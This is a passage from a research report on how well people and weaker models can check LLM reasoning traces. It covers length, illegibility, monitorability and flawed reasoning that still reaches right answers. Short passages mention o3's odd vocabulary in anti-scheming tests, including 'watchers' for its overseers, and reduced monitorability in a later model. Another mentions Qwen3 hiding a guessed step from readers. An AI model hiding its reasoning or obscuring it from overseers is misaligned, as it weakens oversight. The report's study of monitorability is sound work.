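In this formula, Tᵢ is the length of response i and T̂ᵢ is the number of tokens up to the end of its first correct thought. If the response has no correct thought, the two are equal and the response scores 0. The ellipse example scores 1 − 411/7,681, or about 0.95. R1's wrong responses averaged 0.654 on the hardest problems in MATH500 and 0.370 on the 2024 AIME. Taken at face value, the MATH500 score implies that, on average, about two thirds of a wrong response came after R1 had found a workable approach.

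These scores depend on how thoughts are judged correct. Wang and colleagues gave two smaller models, both trained on R1's output, the problem, the right answer and one thought. They counted the thought as correct if either model assigned full confidence that it could lead to the answer. By this standard, over 70% of the wrong responses contained at least one correct thought. But in a test on 55 thoughts that had led to wrong answers, the method counted about 18% as correct. If these errors were independent, a response with six incorrect thoughts would have a 70% chance of containing at least one that was counted as correct. The errors are probably not independent, so the inflation is hard to estimate, but the reported figure of over 70% is likely to be too high.

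Better evidence comes from changing the model's behavior. Wang and colleagues penalized words that signal a switch to another approach, such as "alternatively", making QwQ-32B-Preview less likely to produce them. They report that its accuracy rose on all their test sets without retraining. The benefit depends on the penalty's settings. Accuracy on AIME problems from 2022 and 2023 ranged from 35.2% to 39.8% across 20 combinations.

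*SmartSwitch* (2025) later found a similar pattern on MATH500, where underthinking is more frequent on harder problems and in wrong answers. *SteadyThought* (2026) still treats underthinking as unsolved, because most existing remedies suppress useful switches along with premature ones. Its method finds a point where a model switched approaches and makes the model continue with the earlier one, without further switches, until it reaches an answer. This tests more directly whether the model gave up too early, because the model itself has to finish the work.

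A person reading a failed trace may therefore find the right idea near the beginning, thousands of tokens before the mistaken answer.

### Whether longer traces are more often wrong

The length of a trace is easy to measure, even when the developer of a hosted model withholds the raw text. If longer traces more often lead to wrong answers, a user could use length to decide which answers to check, without reading any reasoning. Zellinger and Thomson tested this in *Fail Fast, or Ask* (July 2025) on 500 questions from the hardest level of the MATH benchmark. They set aside the questions on which a model had written the most tokens, as if to pass them to a human expert, and measured the error rate on the rest.

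| Model | Error rate on all questions | Average output tokens | Result of setting aside the longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 2.8% | 10,800 | About 1% errors after setting aside 7.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 5.8% | 9,800 | About 3% errors after setting aside 20% |
| OpenAI o3 | 3.8% | 2,200 | No improvement |

For all three models, accuracy stayed level up to a certain reasoning length and then fell, but o3's fell later and less, and length would not have helped a user find its mistakes. Zellinger and Thomson suspect that unpublished optimizations by OpenAI weakened the link between the length of o3's reasoning and its uncertainty.

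Even for Qwen3, length is a crude signal of error. An error rate of 2.8% on 500 questions is 14 wrong answers. Setting aside the longest 7.5% of responses removes 37 or 38 questions and leaves about 5 wrong answers, so roughly 9 of the removed responses were wrong and about three quarters were right. A long trace is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't show whether there is a mistake or where it is.

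Harder problems lead to both longer traces and more wrong answers, so a correlation between length and errors does not show that length causes errors. Suppose a model gets 1% of 400 easy questions wrong and 10% of 100 hard ones, and writes its longest traces on the hard ones. Its overall error rate is 2.8%. Setting aside the 100 longest traces lowers this to 1%, even if trace length had no effect on any answer. Zellinger and Thomson compare this to a hospital that gives its strongest medicine only to the sickest patients, where a naive analysis would show that patients who take the medicine die more often.

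One way around this problem is to compare traces for the same question. Marjanović and colleagues had R1 attempt each of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME 50 times, and sorted the attempts at each problem by length. For many problems, accuracy rose with length, peaked and then fell, and the average over all 30 did the same. They found similar curves for Qwen3 and gpt-oss. When R1 multiplied two numbers, it was always right with up to 6 digits and almost always wrong with more than 12, whatever the length of the trace. Between 7 and 11 digits, accuracy again rose with trace length and then fell.

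The difficulty of the question can't explain this result, since every attempt was at the same question. But an attempt that starts badly may become long *because* it is failing. In one very long attempt at a geometry problem, R1 tried formula after formula, wrote that it had been "struggling for hours", and finally guessed. The 32,000-token limit may also contribute to the decline, if R1 reached it before answering in some of its longest attempts.

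The extra reasoning sometimes does harm. When multiplying 420,107,355 by 931,062,128, R1 first found the correct product, 391,146,047,934,751,440. While checking it, R1 split the product into two parts, 391,020,000,000,000,000 and 126,047,934,751,440. Instead of adding them, it wrote the digits of the second after the leading digits of the first and answered 391,020,126,047,934,751,440, which is about a thousand times too large. A checker who trusted the last calculation over the earlier ones would have accepted the wrong number.

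To measure the effect of length itself, researchers have to control it. Zellinger and Thomson cite earlier experiments in which making a model reason for longer improved its accuracy, although its longest traces were also the most often wrong. Marjanović and colleagues cut R1's traces short and found evidence against a benefit from longer reasoning only on easy problems, where nearly half the text was unnecessary. For a checker, an unusually long trace suggests that the model found the question hard.

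### A complete trace from DeepSeek's training data

The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* contains a full trace for a competition problem, a small example of what a checker has to deal with. A partly trained R1, rather than R1-Zero, wrote the trace. DeepSeek kept it as fine-tuning data after discarding wrong answers and the messier traces, so its researchers considered it good enough to imitate.

The 395,285 mathematical samples in that data averaged 6,094 tokens. The model's unfiltered output was probably longer, since wrong traces tend to be longer than correct ones.

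The problem defines Sₙ as the smallest possible value of

√(1² + a₁²) + √(3² + a₂²) + … + √((2n − 1)² + aₙ²)

where a₁, …, aₙ are positive numbers that add up to 17. For exactly one positive integer n, Sₙ is also an integer, and the task is to find that n. A complete solution needs three steps.

1. Show that the sum cannot be smaller than √(n⁴ + 289). Each term is the length of a line segment that goes aₖ across and 2k − 1 up. Placed end to end, the segments lead from the point (0, 0) to the point (17, n²), because the first n odd numbers add up to n². No path between two points is shorter than the straight line, and the length of that line is √(17² + n⁴).
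2. Show that the sum can be this small. If aₖ = 17(2k − 1)/n², all the segments lie along the straight line. So Sₙ = √(n⁴ + 289).
3. Find the n that makes this an integer m. Then m² − n⁴ = 289, or (m − n²)(m + n²) = 289. The only ways to write 289 as a product of two positive integers are 17 × 17, which would make n zero, and 1 × 289, which gives m = 145 and n² = 144. So n = 12.

The model starts with the geometric idea, describing each term as the hypotenuse of a right triangle. It works out that the path leads to (17, n²) and even mentions a single straight line. It then drops the idea on the grounds that it cannot change the number of segments. This is a mistake, because n separate segments can all lie on one line.

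Next the model uses Lagrange multipliers, a method from calculus for finding the largest or smallest value of a quantity under a constraint. It sets the derivatives to zero, finds that each aₖ must be proportional to 2k − 1, and arrives at √(n⁴ + 289). The model then writes, "Wait, that seems too simplified", rechecks its calculation and finds no error. It factors 289, gets n = 12 and confirms that S₁₂ is 145. Finally it considers whether this is the only solution and concludes that it is from the wording of the question, although the factoring had already proved it.

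The answer and every calculation are correct, but the model never shows that it has found a minimum, which Sₙ is by definition. Setting derivatives to zero finds *stationary points*, which can be minima, maxima or neither. The model's recheck covers only the algebra it had already done. It could have justified the minimum in one sentence by noting that each term is a convex function of aₖ (its graph curves upward), so a stationary point of the sum must be the minimum. The straight-line argument would also have worked.

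The tidy solution after the trace has the same gap. It mentions the triangles and the total distances across and up, then moves straight to Lagrange multipliers. Someone checking only the solution would have to supply the missing step themselves. The trace contains a better clue, but it is in a passage the model abandoned, which a careful reader would normally set aside.

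## Traces that cannot be read at all, and the dispute over how common they are

The traces described so far are long, repetitive or in two languages, but a patient reader who knows the languages can follow most of their sentences. Some traces also contain passages that nobody can follow. In October 2025, Arun Jose reported in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* that several well-known models write such passages, measuring a defect that DeepSeek had only described. Later discussions kept citing his results until a rerun in 2026 showed that the figures for R1 probably came from a badly configured server.

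### Jose's study

Jose tested ten reasoning models: DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero, QwQ, Qwen3-235B and six of Anthropic's Claude models. For comparison, he added four models he didn't count as reasoning models: DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and two models trained on R1's output. All 14 answered graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond. Jose removed the multiple-choice options to make the questions harder.

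GPT-4o then scored the traces for unreadability, with 1 the clearest and higher scores worse. It also scored pieces of about 5,000 characters separately, so that Jose could see where a trace became harder to read. In his examples, text with a score of 3 is somewhat condensed, and text above 5 is hard to follow. One R1 trace is about how many products a chemical reaction can have. It starts in ordinary English, but a later piece, which scored 7, contains "SO sulfuric Isaac get earlierDeut" in the middle of a chemical argument.

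The four reasoning models from DeepSeek and the Qwen family all sometimes wrote unreadable passages, but always followed them with a clear final answer. The Claude models did not write such passages, and DeepSeek-V3 almost never did. Because DeepSeek-V3 shares a base model with R1 and R1-Zero, Jose concluded that reinforcement learning was the likely cause. Traces usually began clearly and became harder to read. Unreadable text was also more common on harder questions, even after Jose adjusted for trace length.

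Jose then tested whether the unreadable text helped the model. He cut QwQ's traces at the first piece that scored 6 or more and made the model answer immediately. Accuracy fell by 53%, and the number of incorrect answers rose by 36% (GPT-4o could also grade an answer as partly correct). He took this as evidence that QwQ uses the unreadable text.

The cut also removes any useful reasoning that comes after the nonsense begins. Suppose a model solves the pencil problem by writing "4 × 12 = 48, lantern lantern 48 − 18 lantern = 30". Cutting at the first "lantern" also removes the subtraction, so the model may answer wrongly even though "lantern" never helped it. Jose repeated the test with pieces of 500 characters and got similar results. Smaller pieces make the cut more precise, but it still discards everything that comes later. A better test would delete only the meaningless words, but Jose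 doubts that current models could do this reliably, because the relevant words scattered through the nonsense are hard to pick out.

Another of his experiments counts against the idea that unreadable reasoning is especially powerful. QwQ answered each question 100 times, and Jose compared readable and unreadable attempts at the same question. The readable attempts were more often correct on some questions and less often correct on others. The average correlation was 0.061, close to zero. If QwQ had developed a private code that worked better than English, its unreadable attempts should have done better. Jose therefore thought a code unlikely and preferred the explanation that training had reinforced words that merely prompt the model to go on to its next step.

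### The rerun on a different host

The blogger nostalgebraist had used R1 a lot and almost always found its traces readable. To nostalgebraist, the garbled examples in Jose's paper looked more like the output of a faulty server. R1 is an open-weight model, so any company can host it, and Jose had sent his questions through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to such companies. It is apparently easy to set up a server for R1 incorrectly, and the model then occasionally produces what look like random words.

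In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (2026), nostalgebraist describes rerunning Jose's code with R1 on a different host. Jose's requests had gone to Targon, a host that no longer offered the model. The first rerun used Novita and Azure, but many Azure responses ended before the final answer, so the main comparison uses only Novita. Both runs in that comparison cover the same 100 questions, with three responses to each, graded by GPT-4o.

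| Measure for R1 | Jose's run (Targon) | Rerun (Novita) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean unreadability score | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Traces scoring 3 or more | 79.3% | 33% |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partly correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No trace in the rerun scored above 5. The grader's complaints about the three that scored 5 concerned repetition, unclear phrasing and complicated chemical notation. (Jose's paper gives 29.4% as the share of R1 traces with very high scores, a figure that nostalgebraist could not reproduce from Jose's published files. Either figure is far above zero.)

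The difference in readability alone would not show which host was at fault. Targon and Novita seem to have used the same compression, which stores R1's parameters as less precise numbers, though Jose had earlier believed that the hosts with readable traces were the ones serving a compressed version. Accuracy is better evidence, because a damaged model should do worse. If the 300 or so responses in each run are independent, the gain in correct answers is about one standard error and could easily be chance, while the drop in incorrect answers is about three standard errors.

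Of the 60 traces in Jose's run that scored 7 or more, 42 led to incorrect answers. On the questions where Targon's traces were worst, 78% of its answers were incorrect, compared with 48% of Novita's. Part of this gap would probably have appeared even if Targon had run the same questions again, since questions picked for their worst results tend to give better results the second time. DeepSeek no longer offers R1 through its own service, so there is also no reference version to compare with.

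### What Jose conceded and what he defended

Replying to the rerun, Jose called the evidence "pretty convincing" and accepted that faulty hosting had contaminated his results. He wrote that his paper did not support some of its claims, and that he should have tested each host's accuracy before relying on it. He also mentioned other feedback that GPT-4o had given some traces high scores for being hard to follow even though they were not unreadable, but he thought this was a smaller problem than the hosting.

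He defended the results of the experiments on whether models use unreadable text, because these were mostly on QwQ and he thought the Qwen models depended less on the host, though he was not confident of this. He also argued that unreadable traces can still be useful to the model despite their higher error rate, since a garbled passage may be worse than a clear one but better than no reasoning at all. The two agreed on this point, as nostalgebraist had only meant that R1 would have done at least as well with readable traces.

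The rerun covers only R1. Nobody has published a similar comparison of hosts for R1-Zero (mean score 4.59 in Jose's study) or QwQ (3.78). If R1-Zero also ran on a faulty server, its score is as doubtful as R1's, which leaves DeepSeek's own description as the main evidence that its traces are hard to read. But a faulty server doesn't easily explain why Jose found that the final answers were always clear, because it should garble them as well as the traces, as nostalgebraist has seen happen.

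*What counts as illegible reasoning?* (2026) describes another attempt to reproduce unreadable traces in open models. R1 did not produce them as expected from Jose's paper. Different grading models also disagreed about how unreadable a trace was, and some seemed to mark traces down for containing Chinese, even where the Chinese made sense. According to the post, such scores are useful for a first pass through many traces, but too imprecise to settle whether unreadable text helps a model. In a follow-up experiment, QwQ received a complete trace and had only to answer. Traces with worse readability scores led to more correct answers, but the effect disappeared after controlling for length.

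### Producing nonsense on purpose

Although the R1 figures are unreliable, reinforcement learning can teach a model to write nonsense. In *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, a project from the fall 2025 round of the research program SPAR, researchers tried to make this happen. They used the algorithm behind DeepSeek's R1-Zero to train two small models that had already been fine-tuned on R1's output. They varied the sampling temperature, which makes improbable tokens more likely as it rises.

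At a temperature of 1.5, and with a small added reward for unpredictable text, the 1.5-billion-parameter model gradually filled its responses with stray symbols, scraps of code and words from many languages. Its accuracy on grade-school math held steady or rose. The researchers saw little or no such nonsense at a temperature of 1.3 or without the added reward. But on a larger and harder set of problems, it appeared even without the added reward, and the model kept producing some of it at an ordinary temperature.

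In one problem, a girl earns $80 a week babysitting and gets $240 for her old phone, and the model has to work out how many weeks she must babysit to buy an $800 phone. The trace is full of nonsense, but the two calculations are intact: $800 − $240 = $560, and $560 / $80 = 7. A person could cross out the nonsense and check the rest. The researchers found the same in nearly all their examples and concluded that the model had learned to ignore the nonsense rather than to reason in it.

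This is what one would expect from a reward that applies to the whole response. The researchers also rewarded one model for moving *away* from its reference model, the reverse of the penalty in R1-Zero's training. The trained model often solved the problem readably and then added hundreds of tokens of repeated punctuation. They also tried tight length limits, hoping that the model would compress its reasoning into something unreadable that still worked, but found no good example. They point out that a temperature of 1.5 is unrealistic, so their results show that training can produce nonsense, but not how often ordinary training does. The models and most of the problems were also much easier to study than a large model working on GPQA.

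### Readability and coverage scores

Scores from Google DeepMind suggest that unreadable traces are rare when a model answers correctly. Emmons and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro score each trace from 0 to 4 for readability and for coverage. Before using these scores, they checked whether damaging a trace lowered them.

They began with one chemistry problem and a trace that a person had judged perfect. They made its explanations increasingly flowery or meaningless, or removed increasing amounts of the working, and revised the grader's instructions until its scores matched their own. They altered a larger set of traces by encoding the text, rewriting it in an invented language or switching languages every few words. These changes reduced readability to between 0% and 50% of the maximum. Removing paragraphs, or a step that a model had identified as important, lowered coverage but often left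 readability high.

The grader can therefore detect severe damage of the kinds Emmons and colleagues thought of. They acknowledge that models may produce traces that are unreadable or incomplete in other ways, which would make the scores too high.

They then scored correct responses from five models on hard problems in science, mathematics and visual puzzles. The table shows the average scores as percentages of the maximum. The last column shows the results of repeating the scoring with a smaller grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

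| Model | Readability | Coverage | Readability, smaller grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 99.4 | 99.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 99.7 | 96.7 | 99.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2 | 98.1 | 97.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 97.3 | 95.3 | 93.6 |

Every trace got at least 2 of the 4 points for readability. The grader found repetitive, circular or convoluted text, and R1 sometimes switched to Chinese. The coverage scores revealed more serious gaps. Some R1 traces lacked most of the necessary calculations, and some gpt-oss traces never mentioned the solution the model then gave. Qwen3 sometimes guessed at a crucial step and hid the guess. Such cases were rare, but they left readers unable to verify the answer from the trace.

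R1's near-perfect readability is very different from Jose's result, possibly in part because Emmons and colleagues scored only traces that led to correct answers, while most of Jose's worst traces led to incorrect ones. This cannot fully explain the gap. In Jose's run, 18 of the 60 worst traces led to correct or partly correct answers, about a tenth of all such answers, and Emmons and colleagues found no R1 trace anywhere near as bad. Different graders and scales may explain some of the remaining gap, and the faulty host probably explains much of it.

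A trace can score high and still be hard to check, because the scoring deliberately ignores wrong turns and excess length. In one example from the grader's instructions, a model has to find the hypotenuse of a right triangle with legs of 3 and 4. It correctly gets 5 from the Pythagorean theorem, but then rejects this result and uses a nonexistent "Newton's law of triangles" to get 2.92. Its final answer is 5. Emmons and colleagues give this trace full marks for both properties, because the necessary reasoning is there and a reader can follow it. But a student who used the trace to check the answer would see the model abandon the right solution for a false one.

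Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that coverage scores also depend on the grader's ability, because a strong model may not detect a missing step that it can easily supply itself. They advise against using the scores as a training goal, because a model could learn to score well without becoming easier to monitor.

### Whether a weaker model can use the trace

Roytburg and colleagues avoid asking a strong model for its opinion. They give a weak model the beginning of a trace, let it continue, and record whether it reaches the right answer. If each step is explained well enough, the weak model should succeed more often as it sees more of the trace. Their main score, which they call transfer utility, is the average success rate over all the starting portions:

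U = (1/K) Σ A(x)

Here A(x) is the weak models' accuracy after they see the first x percent of the steps, and the sum runs over K portions, in increments of 2 percent. If a weak model succeeded 20% of the time after seeing a quarter of the trace, 40% after half, 60% after three quarters and 80% after all of it, its average would be 50%.

The researchers collected 84,396 traces from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles from law school admission tests. The weak models were Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and a 1-billion-parameter Llama. The table gives the results for six of the 12. A rank of 1 is best, and for length the shortest is best.

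| Model | Accuracy | Rank on transfer utility | Rank on length |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 81% | 11 | 4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 76% | 9 | 5 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 11 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 | 2 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 | 12 |

Roytburg and colleagues conclude that the best-performing models write the traces that are least useful to weaker models. This fits the two gpt-oss models, but Kimi and R1, the next most accurate, rank first and third in transfer utility. The correlation between accuracy and transfer utility is only −0.39. Trace length has a stronger correlation with transfer utility, at 0.68, so models that write more tend to help weaker models more.

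A long trace could help just because it states the answer early. To rule this out, the researchers recalculated the scores using only the text before the correct answer first appears. The new ranking had an average correlation of 0.84 with the original. Short traces may therefore leave out steps that a weak model needs and a strong one doesn't. In this report's terms, transfer utility is closer to a measure of coverage than of readability.

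The researchers also tested whether transfer utility predicts how well small models can tell correct traces from incorrect ones. In some of the incorrect traces, a larger model had planted a wrong answer partway through and carried it to the end. Others contained natural errors, on problems that most of the 12 models had failed. On the mathematics problems, small models wrongly rejected fewer traces from models with high transfer utility. With Phi-3-Mini as the checker, the rank correlation between transfer utility and precision, the share of rejected traces that were wrong, was 0.90 for planted errors and 0.87 for natural ones. Adjusting for length reduced the correlation for natural errors to 0.48.

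The checkers' success with planted errors poorly predicted their success with natural ones. For traces by gpt-oss-120b, a score combining errors caught and false alarms avoided (1 is perfect) fell from 0.83 with planted errors to 0.47 with natural ones. For R1's traces, it fell only from 0.90 to 0.85. On the graduate-level science questions, transfer utility predicted nothing after the researchers accounted for length. They suggest that small models lack the scientific knowledge to check such traces, however clear the writing is. A person without the right training would have the same difficulty.

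Roytburg and colleagues did not test people, and they warn that what helps a weak model may differ from what helps a human reader. Length is the most likely reason for a difference, since a person may lose track or stop reading partway through a 5,000-token trace that a small model can process in full. R1's traces do well on transfer utility even though they are among the longest and most repetitive in the comparison. Finishing a solution is also a different task from finding a mistake in it, because a weak model can pick up a useful equation and continue correctly without checking the line before it.

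Emmons and colleagues did compare their grader with their own judgment, but only on the handmade chemistry examples. Neither team measured how long people need to check a trace, whether they can name the faulty step, or how often they accept a fluent but wrong argument. Measuring these would require experiments with human readers.

### Odd vocabulary in OpenAI's traces

The best-documented strange traces come from OpenAI's o3, whose raw traces ordinary users cannot see. Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deceptive behavior, published excerpts in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025). In one, o3 writes "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". In others, it uses "watchers" to mean the people overseeing it, which a reader could work out after seeing several traces.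 The researchers could not work out what many of the other words meant.

In the discussion under *the unintelligibility is ours*, a 2026 essay on unreadable traces, one participant pointed to a finding in the o3 paper that "overshadow", one of these words, appeared up to 60,000 times as often as in ordinary web text. It was more common in answers to GPQA questions than in tests for deceptive behavior. A researcher behind the o3 findings added that the repetitive strings seem to come almost entirely from safety training, which OpenAI applied after training the model to solve problems. Before that stage, the traces were less repetitive, but familiar words had already begun to shift in meaning.

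The participants disagreed about whether o3 is typical. According to nostalgebraist, no other developer's models produce traces nearly as strange, even models more capable than o3. The o3 researcher replied that outcome rewards produce this kind of drift by default, and that other developers may have trained their models' traces to look normal. Outsiders usually cannot check whether a developer has done this. nostalgebraist objected that this reply also makes the claim about the default hard to test, because one can attribute any readable trace to hidden training and count any unreadable one as confirmation.

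Jose took the Claude models' readable traces as a sign that strong models need not write nonsense. But according to nostalgebraist in the same discussion, Anthropic has said that it directly rewarded or penalized the traces of earlier Claude models. It stopped with Claude 4.5 but still fine-tuned the newer models on traces from the older ones. The readability of Claude's traces therefore cannot show what outcome rewards alone would have produced, though it does suggest that a developer can keep traces readable in a very capable model.

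The essay examines a milder defect in DeepSeek V3.2, which writes full sentences early in a trace, then starts dropping verbs and the spaces after commas. On puzzles about animals, it shortened "Dog" to "Dg" and "Fish" to "Fs". These abbreviations save no tokens, although they look like the start of a compressed private language, given that DeepSeek penalized long traces in training. "Dog" is one token and "Dg" is two, and one passage took 92 tokens with the abbreviations and 89 with the words written out.

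The essay attributes V3.2's shorthand to imitation of the hurried human notes in its training data. The model's occasional Chinese supports this, since one trace contains a wrong character that sounds the same as the right one, a mistake people make when they type Chinese by pronunciation. Readers can usually decode such shorthand, but it slows down checking. The essay relies on its author's reading of hundreds of traces from open models and doesn't count how often each defect occurs.

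Evidence on OpenAI's later models is mixed. Participants in the discussion noted that published excerpts from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max contain some of the same odd words as o3's. They also quoted the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's own report on that model, which includes Apollo Research's finding that 0.55% of the tokens in its traces were in a non-Latin script, against 0.016% for GPT-5. Many of the non-Latin words made sense as replacements for English ones, and such words were more common where the reasoning had begun to loop. Odd language therefore persisted after o3, but this evidence doesn't show what share of whole traces a person would be unable to follow.

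In September 2026, OpenAI reported reduced monitorability in GPT-6 Astra. That finding concerns monitoring for misbehavior, not whether people can check that a solution is correct.

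## Right answers reached through missing or invalid steps

Garbled text is easy to notice, but a trace in clear English can still include an invalid step or omit one that the answer depends on. An outcome reward does not directly discourage either fault. In the pencil problem, a school opens 4 boxes of 12 pencils and the teachers hand out 18. Suppose a model in training attempts it four times, and GRPO, the algorithm used to train R1-Zero, compares the four responses.

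| Trace | Fault | Accuracy reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "4 × 12 = 48. 48 − 18 = 30." | None | 1 | 0.58 |
| "4 × 12 = 48, so 30 remain." | Missing subtraction | 1 | 0.58 |
| "4 × 12 = 46. 46 − 18 = 30." | Two errors that cancel | 1 | 0.58 |
| "4 × 12 = 48. 48 − 18 = 20." | One slip at the end | 0 | −1.73 |

In the third trace, the product is 2 too low, but the faulty subtraction cancels that error, so the answer is right. Training strengthens this trace exactly as much as the one with valid steps.

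Errors also cancel in the traces of real models. Yu and colleagues give an example from a model trained with outcome rewards on hard MATH problems. The model was asked for the area of the region where y ≥ |x| and y ≤ 3 − |x|. This region is a square with diagonals of length 3, so its area is 3 × 3 / 2 = 4.5. The model instead describes a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), two of which lie outside the region. The triangle has a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, so its area is also 4.5, and the response would receive the full outcome reward.

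### Whether outcome rewards favor sound reasoning anyway

Sound reasoning leads to right answers more often than unsound reasoning does, so rewarding answers may improve the reasoning indirectly. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turn this into a theorem. Let α be the chance that a sound trace ends in the right answer, β the same chance for an unsound trace, and p the share of traces that are sound. With large groups of responses, the average advantages under GRPO are:

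sound traces: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

unsound traces: −p(α − β) / σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If α is greater than β, sound traces gain on average and become more common.

Suppose a quarter of a model's traces are sound, and that sound traces give the right answer 80% of the time and unsound ones 20%. The average advantage is then about 0.94 for sound traces and −0.31 for unsound ones, as the theorem predicts. But 15 of every 35 right answers come from unsound traces, and each still gets an advantage of about 1.36, the same as a right answer from a sound trace.

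Wen and colleagues concede that α may not exceed β on every problem. A model may have learned a shortcut in earlier training that gives right answers for wrong reasons, and outcome rewards would then strengthen it. Training also stops favoring sound reasoning on a question once the model gets every attempt at it right, because all the advantages are then zero, whatever the quality of the traces.

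Wen and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with a public recipe similar to R1-Zero's and had a smaller DeepSeek model judge whether each reasoning trace was sound. Among responses with right answers, the share with sound traces began rising in the first training steps and continued to rise slowly. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning. The researchers confirmed some of the judge's verdicts by hand, but far from all.

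*Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) reports a similar partial improvement on grade-school problems. After training on outcome rewards, a model's steps agreed better with one another, as graded by language models. The paper warns against taking this agreement as proof that a solution is valid. The triangle calculation shows why, since the area follows correctly from the base and height but the triangle is the wrong shape.

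Rewarding steps seems to make models less likely to reach right answers through wrong reasoning. In a 2022 study that Puduppully and colleagues describe, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues had people label the errors in solutions to grade-school problems. Models trained with feedback only on final answers got about as many final answers wrong as models trained with feedback on steps, but they reached more of their right answers through wrong steps.

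### How the answer survives a bad step

*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes six kinds of fault in solutions that reach the right answer through unsound reasoning. Four annotators studied such solutions from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on outcome rewards. In one kind of fault, the model gets x = −5 where it should get 5, but the question asks only for |x|. In another, it simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes. The most common fault was applying an operation without checking that it is allowed, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0.

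Crossing out digits is a more serious fault than leaving out the check on x. A reader can add the check in one line, but the digit rule is false and will fail on almost any other fraction.

The sixth kind, which Mang and colleagues call a *miracle step*, is a jump to the correct value after steps that do not lead there. For example, a model works through confused algebra and then writes x = 1003 with no justification. To see where such values come from, the researchers made the model answer without any working and collected its 64 most probable answers. These included the right answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other faults. The model may have remembered answers from its training data, but the researchers note that the evidence is only correlational.

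As a remedy, Mang and colleagues replaced the outcome reward with a score from 0 to 10, which a second model gave by comparing the whole solution with a list of requirements for that problem. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, while errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attribute to longer and more detailed solutions. The share of AIME 2024 problems with at least one correct and sound solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the lists of requirements, supplied the scores used to train the second model, and judged the final solutions. A comparison with human judgments found no sign that Gemini favored the new method, but an independent judge would make the result more convincing.

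VeriLogic, Chen and colleagues' method for training models on logic problems, rewards the verdict and the proof separately. A response with the right verdict but a failed proof earns the reward for the verdict but not the one for the proof. However, the method does not check every sentence of the reasoning.

### Counting invalid traces by program

All these counts depend on a person or a model recognizing a bad step. Puduppully and colleagues avoided this by using synthetic iGSM problems, whose records let a program check each trace. A trace counts as valid if its definitions, inputs, arithmetic and final quantity all pass the checks.

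All arithmetic in these problems is modulo 23, so only the remainder after division by 23 counts. For example, 21 + 18 is 39, which becomes 16. A problem's difficulty is the number of operations it requires.

The researchers trained models with 124 million parameters, about the size of the smallest GPT-2 from 2019, to imitate example traces. They did not use reinforcement learning, so the study cannot show how outcome rewards affect traces. The main model was trained only on valid examples without unnecessary steps, so the study shows how often right answers can come with invalid traces even under nearly ideal conditions. The training problems required at most 15 operations. The table gives the main model's results on 4,096 new problems at each level.

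| Operations required | Answers that were right | Right answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 21 | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| 22 | 67.8% | 21.4% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

In two more training runs, one of them twice as long, the last figure was about 32% and 29%.

At 23 operations, 750 right answers had invalid traces. The program could not parse 352 of these traces, in one example because the model used a symbol it had never defined. Another 14 had errors such as a reference to the wrong symbol. The remaining 384 looked correct on their own and failed only when the program compared them with the problem, nearly always because a step used the wrong quantity. The program found no arithmetic errors, so a reader who only rechecked the arithmetic would have accepted these 384 traces.

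In 377 traces, a step used the wrong quantity but the final answer was still right. In 234 of them the substitution did not change the value, in 119 the model later multiplied the wrong value by zero, and in 4 it never used the value again. In the other 20, the wrong value carried through to the end. One of these 20 problems concerns two national parks. The model calculates a total of 15 animals for the first park, when the correct total is 6. The second park's number of zebra paddocks is 5 more than this total, and its number of cheetah runs is 9 times the difference between the number of zebra paddocks and the total. That difference is 5 with either total, so the number of cheetah runs is still 9 × 5 = 45, or 22 modulo 23.

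Such coincidences are much rarer with ordinary numbers. Only 23 values are possible here, and the right answer is zero in about 15% of the problems. A person might also treat some of the unparseable traces as typos. So 31.6% is probably too high an estimate for ordinary mathematics, even for a model of this size.

Someone checking an answer needs to know how often valid traces end in right answers. At 23 operations, 94% of valid traces did, compared with 32% of invalid ones. A full check of the trace was therefore still good evidence about whether the answer was right, even on problems where a right answer was no longer good evidence that the trace was valid.

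### Traces that help the model and not the reader

Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on altered traces. For one model, they paired each problem with the trace of an unrelated problem. For others, they shuffled together all the words and symbols from the opening sentences and left the rest intact. They also tried traces that compute every quantity in the problem, needed or not, and a model that gives only the answer.

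| Example traces | Right answers, 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, only necessary steps | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
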